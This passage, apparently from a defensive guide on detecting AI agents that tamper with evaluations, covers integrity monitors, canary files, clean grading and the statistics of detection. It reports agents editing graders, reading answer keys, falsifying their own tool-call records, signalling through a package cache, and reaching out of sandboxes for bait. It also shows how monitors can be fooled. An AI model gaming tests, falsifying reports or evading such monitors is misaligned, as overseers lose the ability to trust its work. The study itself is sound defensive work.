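A matching hash shows only that the file was intact when it was checked, so a single check at the end of a run is particularly weak evidence. Suppose an agent edits the grader at 10:02 so that it prints the expected answers, runs it, and restores the original at 10:04. The final hash matches the baseline, but the agent now knows the answers. Checking at intervals helps a little. If a change lasts *d* minutes and the checks come every *T* minutes, the chance of detecting it is *d*/*T* (as long as *d* is less than *T*). Checks every ten minutes have a 20% chance of detecting a two-minute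 edit, but a script can edit, run and restore a file in under a second. A continuous log would record both writes and their order relative to the agent's other actions.

A changed hash also needs interpretation, because an agent that repairs a fault may update a test to match the new correct behaviour. The benchmark's own hidden tests often include the same update. The review rules in *FrogNano* (2026), a paper on training a small programming agent, allow for this. They also require a separate record of whether tampering could have affected the score. An agent that weakens a test the harness will overwrite has only attempted to affect the score, but weakening an unprotected test can hide damage that the agent's repair has done elsewhere in the program.

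### Logs of file access

An access log records each time a program opens, reads or writes a file. The simplest kind works inside the program under observation, for example by replacing Python's function for opening files with one that also logs each call. It can record which script opened the file, but it misses reads by other programs that the script launches. Logging in the kernel, the core of the operating system, captures those reads too, because every program has to go through the kernel to reach a file. On Linux, administrators can use eBPF to run small monitoring programs inside the kernel.

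*Koney* (Kahlhofer, Golinelli and Rass, 2025) describes an open-source tool that uses eBPF to monitor decoy files in Kubernetes, a widely used system for running containers. The operator writes a short policy that gives the decoy's path and contents, such as a false token at `/run/secrets/service_token`, and names the containers that should receive it. Koney can create the file by running shell commands in a live container, which needs no restart but requires a writable file system and basic command-line programs. It can also attach the file as a read-only volume, a separate piece of storage that nobody inside the container can alter. This method requires a restart, which hardly matters in an evaluation that starts a fresh container for every run. However, an agent might notice the extra volume in the container's list of attached storage.

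A monitoring tool called Tetragon watches for any program that reads the decoy, writes to it or maps it into memory. When one does, Tetragon notifies Koney, which identifies the trap and writes an alert in a separate container.

Koney is designed for companies defending their own software, and some of its details could cause problems in an evaluation. It processes the logs only every 30 seconds, so the harness should not delete everything as soon as a short run ends. Tetragon limits how many events it passes on, and a busy cluster can lose some of them, so an agent that opens thousands of files might touch a decoy without triggering an alert. Koney also attaches a description of its traps to each workload it modifies, and an agent with access to the cluster's controls could read that description. Kahlhofer and colleagues did not measure how many accesses Koney catches.

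Even a complete log of file access doesn't show whether the model saw a file's contents, since a broad search may open the file but print only the matching lines. A log that covers only one path also misses access to the same contents under another name, such as a forgotten backup of the answer key.

### Process and network records

A process record lists every program that starts, the command that started it, its parent program and when it stopped. It can show which command led to a suspicious write. It also reveals programs that an agent leaves running to interfere with the grading. *sudo L7* stops these programs before grading, after the automatic checks, and after the grader finishes. METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, found an example when it investigated July's ExploitGym break-in. Its *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026)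 reports that agents set up programs that activated when they submitted their work and sent back information about the scorer.

The best place to record network traffic is a proxy, a machine that all the sandbox's traffic must pass through. *ExploitGym* (Wang, Schiller and colleagues, 2026) lets agents install packages and fetch some necessary build tools through a proxy that blocks all other outside addresses. The proxy's log would show both successful and refused connections.

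A list of destinations can still miss a lot. During the July incident, agents exchanged messages by creating folders in the cache of a package server they had permission to use, according to METR. A list of destinations would have shown this as ordinary package traffic, so the log should also record what was requested. Evaluators also need to monitor incoming traffic. The Decoder reports that in one of AISI's tests, a model ran code on an outside service to try to get into the institute's evaluation infrastructure, which set off a security alert. The sandbox's own network log might have shown only a connection to that service.

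Evaluators without a proxy log can search the transcripts. *The Case for Automated Hyperspecialization* (2026) describes a study in which agents wrote programs to solve logic problems and were not supposed to go online. A script searched the agents' commands for words such as `curl` and `wget`, two common download tools, and passed the matches to an AI reviewer. People then checked every run the reviewer labelled as cheating and some of the others. The search can be done long after the runs, but it misses connections made through a command that contains none of the chosen words.

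### A second score from a clean grader

The evaluator can avoid trusting the grader in the sandbox by grading the agent's work elsewhere. *Sandman* describes a service that extracts the agent's changes, leaves out test configuration files such as `conftest.py`, and applies the rest in a separate container with the official tests restored. Before grading, a script compares the container's network access, memory limit, time zone and other settings with the declared ones. Differences in these settings can change a test result without any tampering, so the check also prevents false alarms when the evaluator compares the sandbox score with the separate container's score.

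Clean grading catches edited tests, altered graders and forged results even if nobody knows how the agent made the changes. *Built on Broken Assumptions (BOBA)* (2026), another programming benchmark, tested 20 submissions that tampered in various ways, for example by renaming tests or adding scripts that Git runs automatically. All 20 scored 0. Five acceptable submissions scored 1, including one with a tampered external copy of pytest. Clean grading had made that tampering harmless, but the score of 1 doesn't show that it took place. To detect attempts, an evaluator must also keep the sandbox's own score and compare it with the clean one.

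The two scores will agree if an agent has read the answer key, because copied answers are correct. They will also agree if the cheat is part of the submitted work, such as a program that behaves differently when it recognises a test's inputs. *BOBA* acknowledges that a benchmark that runs tests cannot prevent this.

To find programs that copy values from the tests, *TestJack* compares the numbers and text strings in the agent's changes with those in the tests. Somebody then has to examine the matches, since a 0 or a standard error message often appears in both for innocent reasons. This approach misses cheats that follow a rule instead of copying a value. In *Truthgate* (2026), a study of cheating by programming agents, a scorer that looked for copied values missed a submission with a special case for all-zero inputs. An AI judge caught it in all six passes.

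In *EvilGenie* (2025), agents solving programming puzzles could easily copy the test answers or edit the test files. Hidden tests with different values improved detection only slightly, while AI judges did very well in unambiguous cases.

A clean grader also keeps any faults in the original tests. *Sandman* graded empty submissions before using its tasks, and they passed on two of them. Two matching scores on tasks like those would mean very little.

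### How ExploitGym checks the route to an answer

A captured flag on a hacking test doesn't show how the agent obtained it, so Wang, Schiller and colleagues treat capturing it as necessary but not sufficient for success. Each ExploitGym target generates its own flag and keeps it where an agent should only be able to reach it by running code with privileges it was not given. Another AI agent then receives the task, the full transcript and everything the tested agent produced, and judges whether the tested agent used the vulnerability named in the task, rather than an easier flaw or a published exploit.

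GPT-5.5 captured 210 flags but succeeded on only 120 tasks by the judge's standard, and Mythos Preview captured 226 but succeeded on 157. In most of the rejected runs, the agent seems to have done real hacking but exploited a flaw other than the intended one, often one it noticed while studying the intended flaw. Wang, Schiller and colleagues regard this as an important sign of capability, so the rejected runs should not all be counted as tampering.

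To test the judges, two of the researchers labelled 59 runs by hand and excluded one that neither could decide. GPT-5.5, working through OpenAI's Codex tool, agreed with them on all of the other 58. Claude Opus 4.6, working through Claude Code, agreed on 56, wrongly accepting 2 of the 28 exploits of unrelated flaws. In the main experiment, the two judges agreed on 294 of 313 tasks, and human reviewers settled the rest. Only Claude judged Mythos Preview's runs. If it accepted such exploits at the same rate there, about five of Mythos Preview's 157 successes would be mistakes, though two errors are too few for a firm estimate.

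A flag is worthless as proof if agents can compute it. METR reports that agents in the July incident worked out the keyed hash behind the flags, and that one agent confirmed a match using the default seed. Flags or bait generated this way need a secret key in place of the default.

### Keeping records out of the agent's reach

An AI judge can be no more reliable than the transcript it reads. *Truthgate* compared two copies of the same record, one in a folder that the agent could edit and one that the harness kept. When the judge read the agent's copy, it caught a secret upload of a fake credential, but a single rewrite of the file fooled it. With the harness's copy, the same judge caught everything that the study's evidence-based scorer caught. None of the ordinary agents touched the editable copy, so the experiment shows that a rewrite can fool the judge but doesn't measure how often agents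 try one.

In about 7% of the transcripts that METR examined from the July incident, agents had falsified some records of their own tool calls. Some had also found editable logs inside their containers, but OpenAI did not rely on those logs. The falsified calls were more serious because they reached the real transcripts. The agents had interfered with the system that carried out their commands, so the harness stored a false account. All the examples METR noticed were small tests, and the steps needed to set them up were still visible in the transcripts.

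Both a stored record and the component that produces it must be beyond the agent's control. A network proxy or a separate grading machine should meet this requirement, but kernel logging does so only while the agent stays inside its container. An agent that breaks out and takes over the host machine can switch logging off, so the host should send each entry to another machine as soon as it is created.

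*Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (2026) recommends storage that accepts new entries but doesn't allow changes to old ones, along with hash chains. In a hash chain, every entry's hash depends on the one before:

hash of entry *n* = H(hash of entry *n* − 1 | contents of entry *n*)

Here H is a cryptographic hash function. If someone alters entry 40 in a log of 100, the stored hashes no longer match from that point on. But anyone who can rewrite the whole file can also quickly recompute the last 61 hashes, so the chain only helps if the evaluator has a recent hash on another machine to compare with. Nor does the chain detect entries that were false when the harness wrote them.

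### An experiment that combined the monitors

In *RewardHackingAgents*, Atinafu and Cohen (2026) tested several of these monitors together on agents that improve machine-learning programs. In each episode, the agent received a fresh folder containing the data and the training and evaluation scripts, and proposed edits to raise the score. The three tasks were assessing credit risk, classifying small photographs, and telling positive sentences from negative ones. The experiment used two small open models, TinyLlama and a version of Qwen.

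An agent could cheat by editing the evaluation script or by reading the test data during training. A hash check covered the script, an access log covered the data, and a comparison of the reported score with a reference score provided supporting evidence. Atinafu and Cohen first ran scripted attacks under four levels of protection, with 120 episodes per level for each model. Both models gave the same results:

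| Protection | Attacks on the evaluator that succeeded | Attacks on the test data that succeeded |
|---|---|---|
| None | 120 of 120 | 120 of 120 |
| Score computed with clean code outside the folder | 0 of 120 | 120 of 120 |
| Test data blocked during training | 120 of 120 | 0 of 120 |
| Both | 0 of 120 | 0 of 120 |

Each defence on its own left the other route unprotected. The attacks in the 120 episodes were scripted and aimed at the two routes that the defences cover, so the table shows that the defences work as intended but doesn't show how well they would work against unscripted attacks.

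The ordinary agents had instructions to improve the score but no instructions to cheat. There were two agent designs, with 240 episodes per protection level and model. When the agents could edit the evaluator, they successfully tampered with it in half of the episodes, and reported scores rose well above the reference. Clean scoring reduced the rate of successful tampering to zero. The log recorded no attempts to read test data, but it ran inside the training program and could have missed reads by other programs.

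The 50% tampering rate reported for both models is suspicious. It would fit one agent design always editing the evaluator and the other never doing so, but Atinafu and Cohen gave only a pooled rate for the two designs. If every episode had an independent 50% chance of tampering, exactly 120 of 240 episodes would involve tampering about 5% of the time for one model, and about once in 380 times for both. The published rate may be rounded, which would make the coincidence much less striking, so the explanation remains a guess.

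If the guess is right, the 50% reflects the mix of designs rather than a tendency of the models. Adding a third design that never tampers would lower it to 33%. The cause could even be how one design turns the model's output into edits. In any case, the figure is a poor basis for predicting how often other agents tamper. The evidence that clean scoring works doesn't depend on the 50% figure.

The false alarm results also need some care. None of the 120 benign episodes per condition set off an alarm, but the benign agent made no edits at all. It could not have changed the evaluator's hash, so the result says little about honest agents that tidy up an evaluation script or fix a fault in it. (Even with a better control, 120 clean episodes could not rule out a false alarm rate of 2%.)

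In 7 benign episodes with TinyLlama and 4 with Qwen, the reported score differed from the reference for no known reason. Atinafu and Cohen reasonably labelled these inconclusive and suggested benchmark noise as a possible cause. But all 11 occurred with no protection, and none occurred when the only protection was blocking the test data, although the evaluator reported its own score in both conditions. If the differences were random, a split like this would have about a 1 in 2,000 chance of occurring.

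The score comparison could also miss tampering, with or without clean scoring. Without it, the reference code was in the agent's folder too, so an agent could have edited both scripts to match. With it, the system replaced the reported score with the trusted one, so no difference could appear. Evaluators who copy this design should always compute the reference score outside the sandbox and keep the agent's reported score unaltered beside it.

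Full protection added about 2% to the median running time of benign episodes. For ordinary agents, clean scoring added about 25–31%, with or without the block on test data. Atinafu and Cohen attribute the larger increase to these agents rerunning the evaluation, which triggers more checks.

### Reading two episode records

Two invented records from the photograph task show how the evidence can agree or conflict. The clean grader ran outside the sandbox in both.

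| Evidence | Episode A | Episode B |
|---|---|---|
| Hash of `evaluate.py` | Changed | Same as the baseline |
| Access log | The agent wrote to `evaluate.py` at 14:07 | No writes to `evaluate.py`, no reads of test data |
| Reported score | 97.0% | 91.2% |
| Clean score | 71.4% | 84.6% |

In episode A, all the evidence is consistent. The saved edit makes the script skip every photograph on which the model's confidence is low, which explains the 25.6-point gap. The evaluator can label the edit as tampering without knowing why the agent made it.

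Neither the hash nor the log explains the 6.6-point gap in Episode B. Chance variation between samples can't explain it either, because both graders marked the same model on the same 10,000 photographs. The two graders may have used different versions of an image library, or another program may have replaced the script for a few seconds, which a log running inside the training program would not record. Under Atinafu and Cohen's rules, the episode would be inconclusive.

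The evaluator can next rerun the unaltered `evaluate.py` in a saved copy of the sandbox. If it gives 91.2%, the cause is still in the sandbox, probably in a library or settings file missing from the hash list. If it gives 84.6%, the cause was present only during the original run, and the evaluator should look for it in the process record. Until the evaluator finds the cause, episode B should count neither as tampering nor as a clean run.

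## Measuring a trap's detection rate and false alarms before use

An untested trap may fail to log an agent that opens the bait, or a routine backup may set off its alarm in every run. Evaluators can find most of these faults beforehand with three sets of runs. In seeded runs, a script, a person or an instructed model tampers with the evaluation, which shows what the trap misses. Honest runs, which contain no tampering, show what causes false alarms. Comparing these with runs of the same tasks without bait shows whether the bait disturbs the agent's work.

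METR had already begun using AI models to monitor its evaluations, but it had no labelled cases to check them with. METR's *MALT* (2025) provides manually reviewed transcripts for this purpose. Some contain behaviour that threatens an evaluation, either arising naturally or prompted by METR. A large group of confirmed benign runs serves as a control.

Evaluators should adjust a trap on one batch of runs and measure its final detection and false-alarm rates on a fresh batch, because a trap tuned to one batch will perform better on that batch than on others.

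### Seeded runs

The simplest seeded run is a script that accesses the bait in many ways while the evaluator checks that each access appears in the log. The script should view the canary file, copy it, run it, compress its folder and read it from Python, because agents do all of these things. Roth, Bercovich and Efroni (2026), in *Hack-Verifiable Terminal Bench*, planted reference solutions and tests in 89 command-line tasks. In one run, the instructions prohibited GLM-5.2 from reading the planted folder's contents. The model had already run two of the files, and it reasoned that running them might be allowed because the rule mentioned only reading.

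A script goes where its author sends it, so it can't show whether a tampering agent would find the bait or use it. Evaluators can test this by instructing a model to cheat. *Hardening Agent Benchmarks with Adversarial Hacker-Fixer Loops* (2026) describes instructing three leading models to look for shortcuts in 1,968 tasks. An AI judge classed 75% of the 4,848 passing runs as hacks. In the rest, the models had solved the task honestly despite their instructions. Evaluators therefore have to confirm that the model tampered in each run they use to measure the detection rate. If it did not in a quarter of them, a trap that catches 60% of real tampering would appear to catch only 45%.

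Evaluators can also replay old attacks. *BenchShield* (Zheng, Di and colleagues, 2026) took the recorded commands of agents that had exploited three public benchmarks and reran them under a new monitoring system. The system flagged 50 of 60 replays, classed 8 as inconclusive and wrongly classed 2 as not using the weakness. The paper's reported accuracy of 96% excludes the inconclusive replays. Counting them as misses gives a detection rate of 83%. Replays test real monitors, but they suit integrity monitors better than bait, because the recorded agent chose its commands before the bait existed and cannot react to it.

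Edited transcripts can't replace live runs for measuring a trap's detection rate. Li, Jin and colleagues (2026) found in *Aligning Autoresearch* that research agents rarely tampered when their instructions forbade it, and then only in a few ways. To get enough variety, they had a model write tampering commands into transcripts of honest runs and adjust the later output to match. Of the 169 cases in their benchmark, 128 were made this way and 41 occurred naturally. The edited cases can test an AI judge that reads transcripts, but they can't test a canary file, because adding a command to a transcript doesn't open the file.

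### Three factors in the detection rate

A trap catches a tampering run only if the agent meets the bait, touches it and leaves a record. The detection rate is the product of three chances, all for runs that involve tampering:

detection rate = P(meets bait) × P(touches it, if met) × P(alarm records it, if touched)

Suppose the agent comes across the bait in 80 of 100 seeded runs, touches it in 64 of those, and sets off the alarm in 60. The detection rate is 0.80 × 0.80 × 0.94, or 60%. Unlike that overall rate, the separate counts show what to repair. Moving the bait could recover some of the 20 runs in which the agent never came across it, more tempting bait could recover some of the 16 in which the agent ignored it, and the 4 unrecorded contacts point to a fault in the logging. The 60% figure is also imprecise, because 60 alarms in 100 runs are compatible with a true rate between about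 50% and 69%.

An attacker's chance of finding a decoy depends heavily on where it is. Ghifiardi (2026), in *Optional Traps*, used small language models as attackers against a mock data service. At first, a debugging page leaked the real access key, and a false key was in a backup file elsewhere. In both sessions with decoys, the model read the real key and exported the records in six requests without touching a decoy. Ghifiardi then closed the leak and put a false key on the same debugging page. The attacker used it in 19 of 20 sessions.

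The large difference may not be due to placement alone, because the later experiment also used a different model and told it which pages to look at. Those directions made the model almost certain to find the bait, so the 19 sessions are better evidence of whether a model touches bait than of whether it finds it. In the remaining session, the model read the page with the false key but presented a key that the service didn't recognise, perhaps because it had copied the false one wrongly. An alarm that also responds to keys that nearly match the false one might have caught this.

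### Why two traps may not catch much more than one

If two traps each catch half of all tampering runs and fail independently, both will miss 25% of those runs (0.5 × 0.5), so together they will catch 75%.

An agent that suspects one planted file will probably be wary of others. Suppose that half of the tampering agents are suspicious, and that each trap catches 20% of the suspicious agents and 80% of the rest. Each trap then catches 50% overall, and two traps together catch 66% (36% of the suspicious agents and 96% of the rest). Five such traps would catch 84%, compared with 97% for five independent ones. In the worst case, suspicious agents avoid every trap and the rest trigger every one, so the detection rate stays at 50% however many traps there are.

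A few clues can be enough for an AI to defeat a whole family of traps. *Say Shibboleth* (2026) cites an AI hacking agent that correctly identified open-source honeypots in 97% of cases when its prompt contained clues for spotting them, and in 19% without the clues. A single technical fault can also disable several traps at once. If two canary files rely on the same logging program and it crashes, neither will trigger an alert.

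Evaluators can put both traps into the same seeded runs and count the runs that set off at least one alarm, so they don't need to assume that the traps are independent.

### Seen, opened and used

Contact with bait comes in degrees, and evaluators can set an alarm at each:

- Seen: the bait's name or contents appeared in output that the agent received.
- Opened: a program read, copied, ran or changed the planted file.
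- Used: the agent logged in with the decoy password, submitted the planted answers or otherwise acted on the bait.

The levels usually follow one another, though a search program can open a file whose name the agent never sees.

The monitors in *Hack-Verifiable Terminal Bench* flag any reading or writing of the planted files. Roth and colleagues call the method "sound but not complete" because every flag reflects a real access, but an agent may cheat in another way. But the planted folder is inside the agent's working directory, so an innocent text search could also raise a flag.

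What an agent does after reading a forbidden file often shows whether it broke the rules deliberately. Gemini 3.1 Pro, which had been told to avoid solution and test files, wrote "I accidentally read a test file!" It may have read the file by accident, but it then deliberately took a value from it.

### Honest runs and the causes of false alarms

Many ordinary actions can bring an honest agent into contact with bait:

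| Cause | How it sets off an alarm | Remedy |
|---|---|---|
| Recursive search | A command such as `grep -r` opens every file under a folder | Set the main alarm at "used" |
| Backup | An archiving program or Git reads the whole project | Record which program opened the file |
| Package installer | It contacts unfamiliar servers and runs its own set-up scripts | List the permitted servers after watching honest installations |
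| Debugging | The agent prints all environment variables, including a decoy password, or reads test code to understand a failure | Treat reading as weak evidence |
| The evaluator's own tools | An integrity monitor opens the canary file to compute its hash | Exclude that program's accesses |

Package installers need particular attention because they were the most common reason for internet use in CAISI's evaluations. False alarms caused by curiosity are harder to filter out. Roth and colleagues acknowledge that agents in their text-based games may have opened files without meaning to cheat, and that a weaker model may trigger a planted bug by mistake.

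Even an alarm that triggers only when an agent uses the bait can be false. In one of Ghifiardi's experiments, an agent with a legitimate job had the correct key in its prompt but still fetched the debugging page, used the false key it found there instead and lost its access. In another experiment, with a different model, the legitimate agent saw the bait but did not use it. If the task's rules forbade using credentials that the agent was not given, the first case would be a real violation, though probably not an attempt to cheat.

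The honest runs used to measure false alarms should resemble the real evaluation as closely as possible. Running the reference solution is a good way to find alarms set off by the task's own tools, but it doesn't explore as a live agent might. Zheng and colleagues had no false alarms in 34 reference runs. In 50 runs with live agents guided towards an honest solution, their system wrongly reported 3 violations and could not decide on 10 more runs. If both kinds of run had the same rate of false violations, all 3 would fall among the live-agent runs about one time in five. The result therefore doesn't prove that live agents cause more false violations, though it would not be surprising if they did. The guidance probably also made these agents explore less than usual.

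The set should include hard tasks for the same reason. Agents search more widely when they are stuck, so a set containing only tasks they solve quickly will make the false alarm rate look too low.

During these trials, the alarms should be too sensitive rather than too strict. CAISI did this with its AI transcript reviewers, starting with "overzealous" ones and removing false positives as people checked the results. Someone also has to check the alarms in supposedly honest runs, because a live agent may have actually tampered.

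### Runs without bait

In *AgentLSD*, Golinelli, Drago and colleagues (2026) used hacking puzzles on small websites to measure how much bait distracts honest agents. They wrote 11 new puzzles, so that no model could recall a published walkthrough, and ran six models on them 605 times in total without bait. They then dropped the four puzzles that models hardly ever solved and added decoys to the other seven.

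Each of the 3,061 runs with bait contained one of 14 decoys, such as a note pointing to a fake admin page, a mention of a fake backup file or a misleading example of a flag. A program inserted the decoy into the website's ordinary pages. The security flaw, the route to the flag and the check on the answer stayed the same, so any difference between runs with and without bait should come from the decoy or from chance.

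Agents that still found the flag typically needed about 20 more turns and 2,000 more reasoning tokens (the small units of text in which a model reasons). The effect on success varied much more. GPT-OSS 120B lost roughly half to two-thirds of its solutions when decoys suggested a false goal or something tempting to explore, while Gemma-4 31B lost almost none. Gemma still needed more turns, and on one easy puzzle a page with a false confirmation raised the number from about 10 to 49. In an evaluation with a tight limit on turns, bait like this could lower the scores of honest models and even change how the models rank.

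Agents doing their assigned task also requested the decoys. Depending on the model, 39% to 57% of the runs with decoys included at least one such request. The agents had been asked to find a flag, and following up a mention of an admin page is a sensible way to do that, so these requests would be worthless as an alarm for tampering. Golinelli and colleagues note that their logs show "exposure and engagement, but not belief".

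The decoys in AgentLSD were meant to mislead, and they appeared on pages that solvers had to read. The size of their effect is therefore a poor predictor for a canary file in an archive folder, but the same method can be used to measure both.

The comparison has to be between whole sets of runs with and without bait, because comparing runs that touched a decoy with those that didn't can be misleading. GPT-OSS solved 28% of the runs in which it took the bait and 65% of those in which it didn't. Some of this gap may reflect trouble that began earlier, since an agent that is already stuck has more time to come across a decoy.

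In a small sample, a decoy that has no effect can appear to lower the solve rate. Golinelli and colleagues ran each combination of model, puzzle, decoy and prompt only five times. If a decoy had no effect and 7 of 10 runs succeeded overall, there would be about a 1 in 12 chance that all five runs without the decoy succeeded but only two of the five with it did. A table with dozens of combinations could easily contain several such drops. To have an 80% chance of detecting a fall in the solve rate from 60% to 50% at the 5% significance level, an evaluator needs nearly 400 runs with the decoy and as many without it. Counting turns and tokens may reveal a disturbance with fewer runs, because these measures can change even when the agent still succeeds.

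AgentLSD acknowledges that it did not control for the effect of adding text to a page. Any added text gives the agent more to read, so some of the extra effort may have had nothing to do with deception. Evaluators can check this with a third set of runs that replaces the bait with an ordinary file of the same size.

Ghifiardi used a similar three-way comparison to separate the effect of bait from the effect of closing the leak. The attacker exported the records in all 20 sessions with the leak open, in none of 20 with it closed, and in none of 20 with it closed and a false key in its place as bait. Closing the leak stopped the exports, and the bait added only detection. With 20 sessions in each group, the experiment was too small to rule out a modest preventive effect from the bait.

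### How many alarms are real

Once the evaluator has estimates of both error rates, the Bayes' rule calculation described earlier can help to choose between alarm levels. Suppose that agents tamper in 2% of 1,000 runs, which makes 20 tampering runs and 980 honest ones. The rates in this example are invented:

| Alarm level | Detection rate | False alarm rate | Real alarms | False alarms | Share real |
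|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Seen | 80% | 30% | 16 | 294 | 5% |
| Opened | 60% | 1% | 12 | 9.8 | 55% |
| Used | 40% | 0.05% | 8 | 0.5 | 94% |

An alarm on opening catches four more tampering runs than an alarm on use, but it also produces about nine more false alarms. Reviewing 22 runs by hand is easy, so the alarm on opening is a good choice for finding cases to examine. The alarm on use is much safer if the harness discards flagged runs automatically. Recording both adds almost no overhead.

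If tampering were ten times rarer, only 11% of the alarms on opening would be real, and 62% of the alarms on use.

The same calculation applies to AI judges that read transcripts. *Terminal Wrench* (2026) reports that a GPT-5.4 judge caught 82% of hacks at a threshold that falsely flagged 5% of honest runs. If 2% of runs involved tampering, the judge would raise about 16 real alarms and 49 false ones per 1,000 runs, so only about a quarter of its alarms would be real.

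The false alarm rate is usually the least reliable number in the calculation. A rate of 0.05% means one false alarm in 2,000 honest runs, and few evaluators will have done that many. If they have done 300 without a false alarm, the true rate could still be as high as 1%. At that rate, only 45% of alarms would be real once the trap is in use, compared with 94% at a rate of 0.05%.

### What silence shows

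The figure of 1% comes from asking how high the true rate could be before a silent result became surprising. If each run independently sets off an alarm with probability *p*, the chance of no alarms in *n* runs is (1 − *p*)^*n*. Setting this to 5% gives the upper bound at 95% confidence:

*p* = 1 − 0.05^(1/*n*) ≈ 3/*n*

The approximation, known as the rule of three, works well once *n* is more than about 30. For 300 runs it gives 1%.

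If a trap raises no alarms in 300 runs, the 95% upper bound on the alarm rate is about 1%. The bound on the tampering rate is higher because the trap misses some tampering. If it catches 60% of tampering runs and false alarms are negligible, the bound is 1% / 0.6, or about 1.7%. At that rate, 300 runs would contain about five cases of tampering, and the trap would catch three on average. It would catch none about one time in 20.

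The result depends directly on the detection rate:

| Detection rate | Upper bound on tampering after 300 silent runs |
|---|---|
| 60% | 1.7% |
| 40% | 2.5% |
| 20% | 5% |
| 5% | 20% |

The detection rate is an estimate. If the 60% was measured on 100 seeded runs, the true rate could be 50%, which would raise the bound to 2%.

The same rule applies to false alarms. Atinafu and Cohen's experiment produced none in 120 honest runs for each condition, which is compatible with a true rate of up to about 2.5%. At that rate, in the example above, only a third of the alarms on opening would be real.

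### Why repeated runs count for less

All these bounds assume independent runs. Evaluators often run one scenario many times, but if something about the scenario discourages agents from tampering, it affects every run. The 120 honest runs in Atinafu and Cohen's experiment came from only three tasks, each run 40 times.

Runs that share a memory are even less independent. Roth and colleagues had models play ten games of Wordle in a row while remembering the earlier ones. Once a model had opened the file with the answer, it almost always did so again. They sensibly counted hacks per series, since ten games with one memory are closer to a single observation than to ten.

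A standard formula from survey statistics gives a rough correction. If there are *m* runs of each scenario, and ρ measures how alike they are (0 for independent runs, 1 for identical results), then:

effective number of runs = total runs / (1 + (*m* − 1)ρ)

Suppose a trap raises no alarms in 300 runs, made up of 30 runs of each of 10 scenarios. If ρ, the correlation between runs of the same scenario, is 0.3, the 300 runs are worth about 31 independent runs. The upper bound on the alarm rate then rises from 1% to about 9%, and the upper bound on the tampering rate rises from 1.7% to about 15%. If runs of the same scenario always give the same result, there are only 10 independent observations, and the upper bound on the alarm rate is 26%.

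Evaluators can't estimate ρ from runs in which no alarm went off, because those runs all have the same result. They have to use seeded runs or earlier evaluations in which some alarms went off. For the same budget, it is nearly always better to run more scenarios with fewer repeats of each.

### When the tested model hides its intent

A seeded run measures how well a trap catches the kind of tampering that testers planted, but agents may tamper in other ways on their own. In Atinafu and Cohen's experiment, bait among the test data could have caught every scripted attack. According to the access log, it would have caught none of the ordinary agents, because they tampered only with the evaluation script.

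Detection rates for AI judges also vary with the material, so a rate measured on one collection of transcripts can be misleading for another. *RH-Detect* (Quan, Opryshko and colleagues, 2026) tested judges on labelled transcripts from several collections. The share of cheating caught by each of the four strongest judges with complete results was 25 to 28 percentage points lower on the two collections of long runs with tools than on the others. The collections differ in tasks, length and kinds of cheating, so it is unclear which difference was responsible.

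Models that hide their intent can also be harder to detect. The judge in *Terminal Wrench* relied partly on what the models wrote about their plans. Its detection rate fell from 82% to 62% when the researchers rewrote the reasoning to remove mentions of hacking, and to 44% when only the actions and their results remained. A file monitor doesn't read the agent's reasoning, so it avoids this loss. But a model that wants to hide its intent may also avoid files that look too convenient, read a password without using it, or change a copied answer before submitting it. A model that the evaluator has simply told to cheat has no reason to do any of this.

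Evaluators can partly correct for this with a second set of seeded runs, in which the instructed model knows that traps may be present and tries to cheat without setting them off. This lets them calculate a separate upper bound for each kind of behaviour. If the trap catches 60% of the models that cheat openly and 20% of those that try to avoid detection, and it stays silent in 300 independent runs, the upper bound is about 1.7% of runs for open tampering and about 5% for careful tampering.

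## How often tested models take the bait

Researchers report that AI models take the bait at rates from under 1% to over 90%. This range comes partly from differences between the models and partly from how tempting the bait was, what the instructions allowed and what the researchers counted as taking it.

### Siren: reaching, using and misusing

O'Rahilly and Kaviani (2026), in *Measuring and mitigating agent sandbox escape with Siren*, ran six Claude models on more than 1,700 scenarios in Siren's 26 weakened sandboxes. The sandboxes range from light isolation to full virtual machines, according to Infobae's *Anthropic puso trampas a sus agentes de IA para ver si escapan* (2026). Some of the scenarios' system administration jobs cannot be finished from inside the sandbox. The bait outside it is a file, a credential or an imitation internet service that would help with the job. Claude wrote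 the texts that tempt the agent to look further, and AI judges discarded any that seemed unrealistic.

Siren has three outcome measures:

- Reaching: the agent looked at something outside the sandbox or tried to get to it.
- Using: the agent used the bait.
- Misusing: the agent used the bait in a way that no reasonable reading of the scenario allows.

The four recent models (Claude Opus 5.5, Sonnet 5.5, Haiku 5.5 and Mythos 5.2) reached outside in 21–32% of scenarios but misused the bait in only 0.6–1.6%. In 1,700 scenarios, that would be roughly 360 to 540 cases of reaching outside and 10 to 27 of misuse. The older Mythos 5.1 misused the bait in 12.7% of scenarios and Mythos 5 in 25.8%.

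The newer models' misuse rate was 0.6–1.6%, but they reached outside the sandbox at least 13 times as often. Punto Informatico's *Anthropic Siren* wrongly reports the misuse rate as the rate at which these models left the sandbox, and concludes from it that the problem has practically gone away.

Use is the relevant measure for an evaluator who wants to protect a score, because an agent that finishes its job with a file it was not supposed to have has spoiled the measurement, even if its behavior could be excused. Misuse better measures a model's willingness to break rules, though such a strict definition leaves out every ambiguous case. Reaching the bait is weak evidence about whether the score is spoiled or the model is willing to break rules, but it matters a lot to whoever has to keep the sandbox sealed.

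Anthropic can explain only part of the improvement. It had added training that discourages crossing boundaries, but Infobae reports that this isn't enough to explain Mythos 5.2's improvement. Clubic reports that this model's use of the outside resources fell during reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from trial and reward. The models also often suspected they were being tested, which may have restrained them.

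### Rules, reporting tools and a command filter

Anthropic tried three ways to keep agents inside the sandbox: a description of it and six rules, tools for reporting flaws in the sandbox, and "auto mode", a filter that checks each command before it runs.

| Addition | Result |
|---|---|
| Description and six rules | Models reached outside 68–96% less often |
| A tool for reporting a flaw | Reaching fell by 7–33 percentage points |
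| That tool and another for seeing earlier reports | Recent models reached outside in 1.1–10% of scenarios |
| All three measures together | Five of six models never misused the bait, and Mythos 5 did so in 0.1% of scenarios |

With the rules, the recent models reached outside in about 2% of scenarios or less, while Mythos 5 still did so in nearly a quarter. The rules reduced reaching outside by at least 68% for every model, so Mythos 5 must have done it in roughly three-quarters of scenarios or more without them. Between a quarter and about a third of its reaches therefore ended in misuse, compared with 2–8% for the recent models. The recent models reach outside less often and are also much less likely to misuse what they find.

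Recent models seem to take the bait mostly because the boundaries are unclear, since they nearly stop once someone states them. Mythos 5 is an exception. It took the bait in almost one scenario in four, even though the rules forbid reading the host machine's files outside the workspace, and it is hard to see how it could have misunderstood that.

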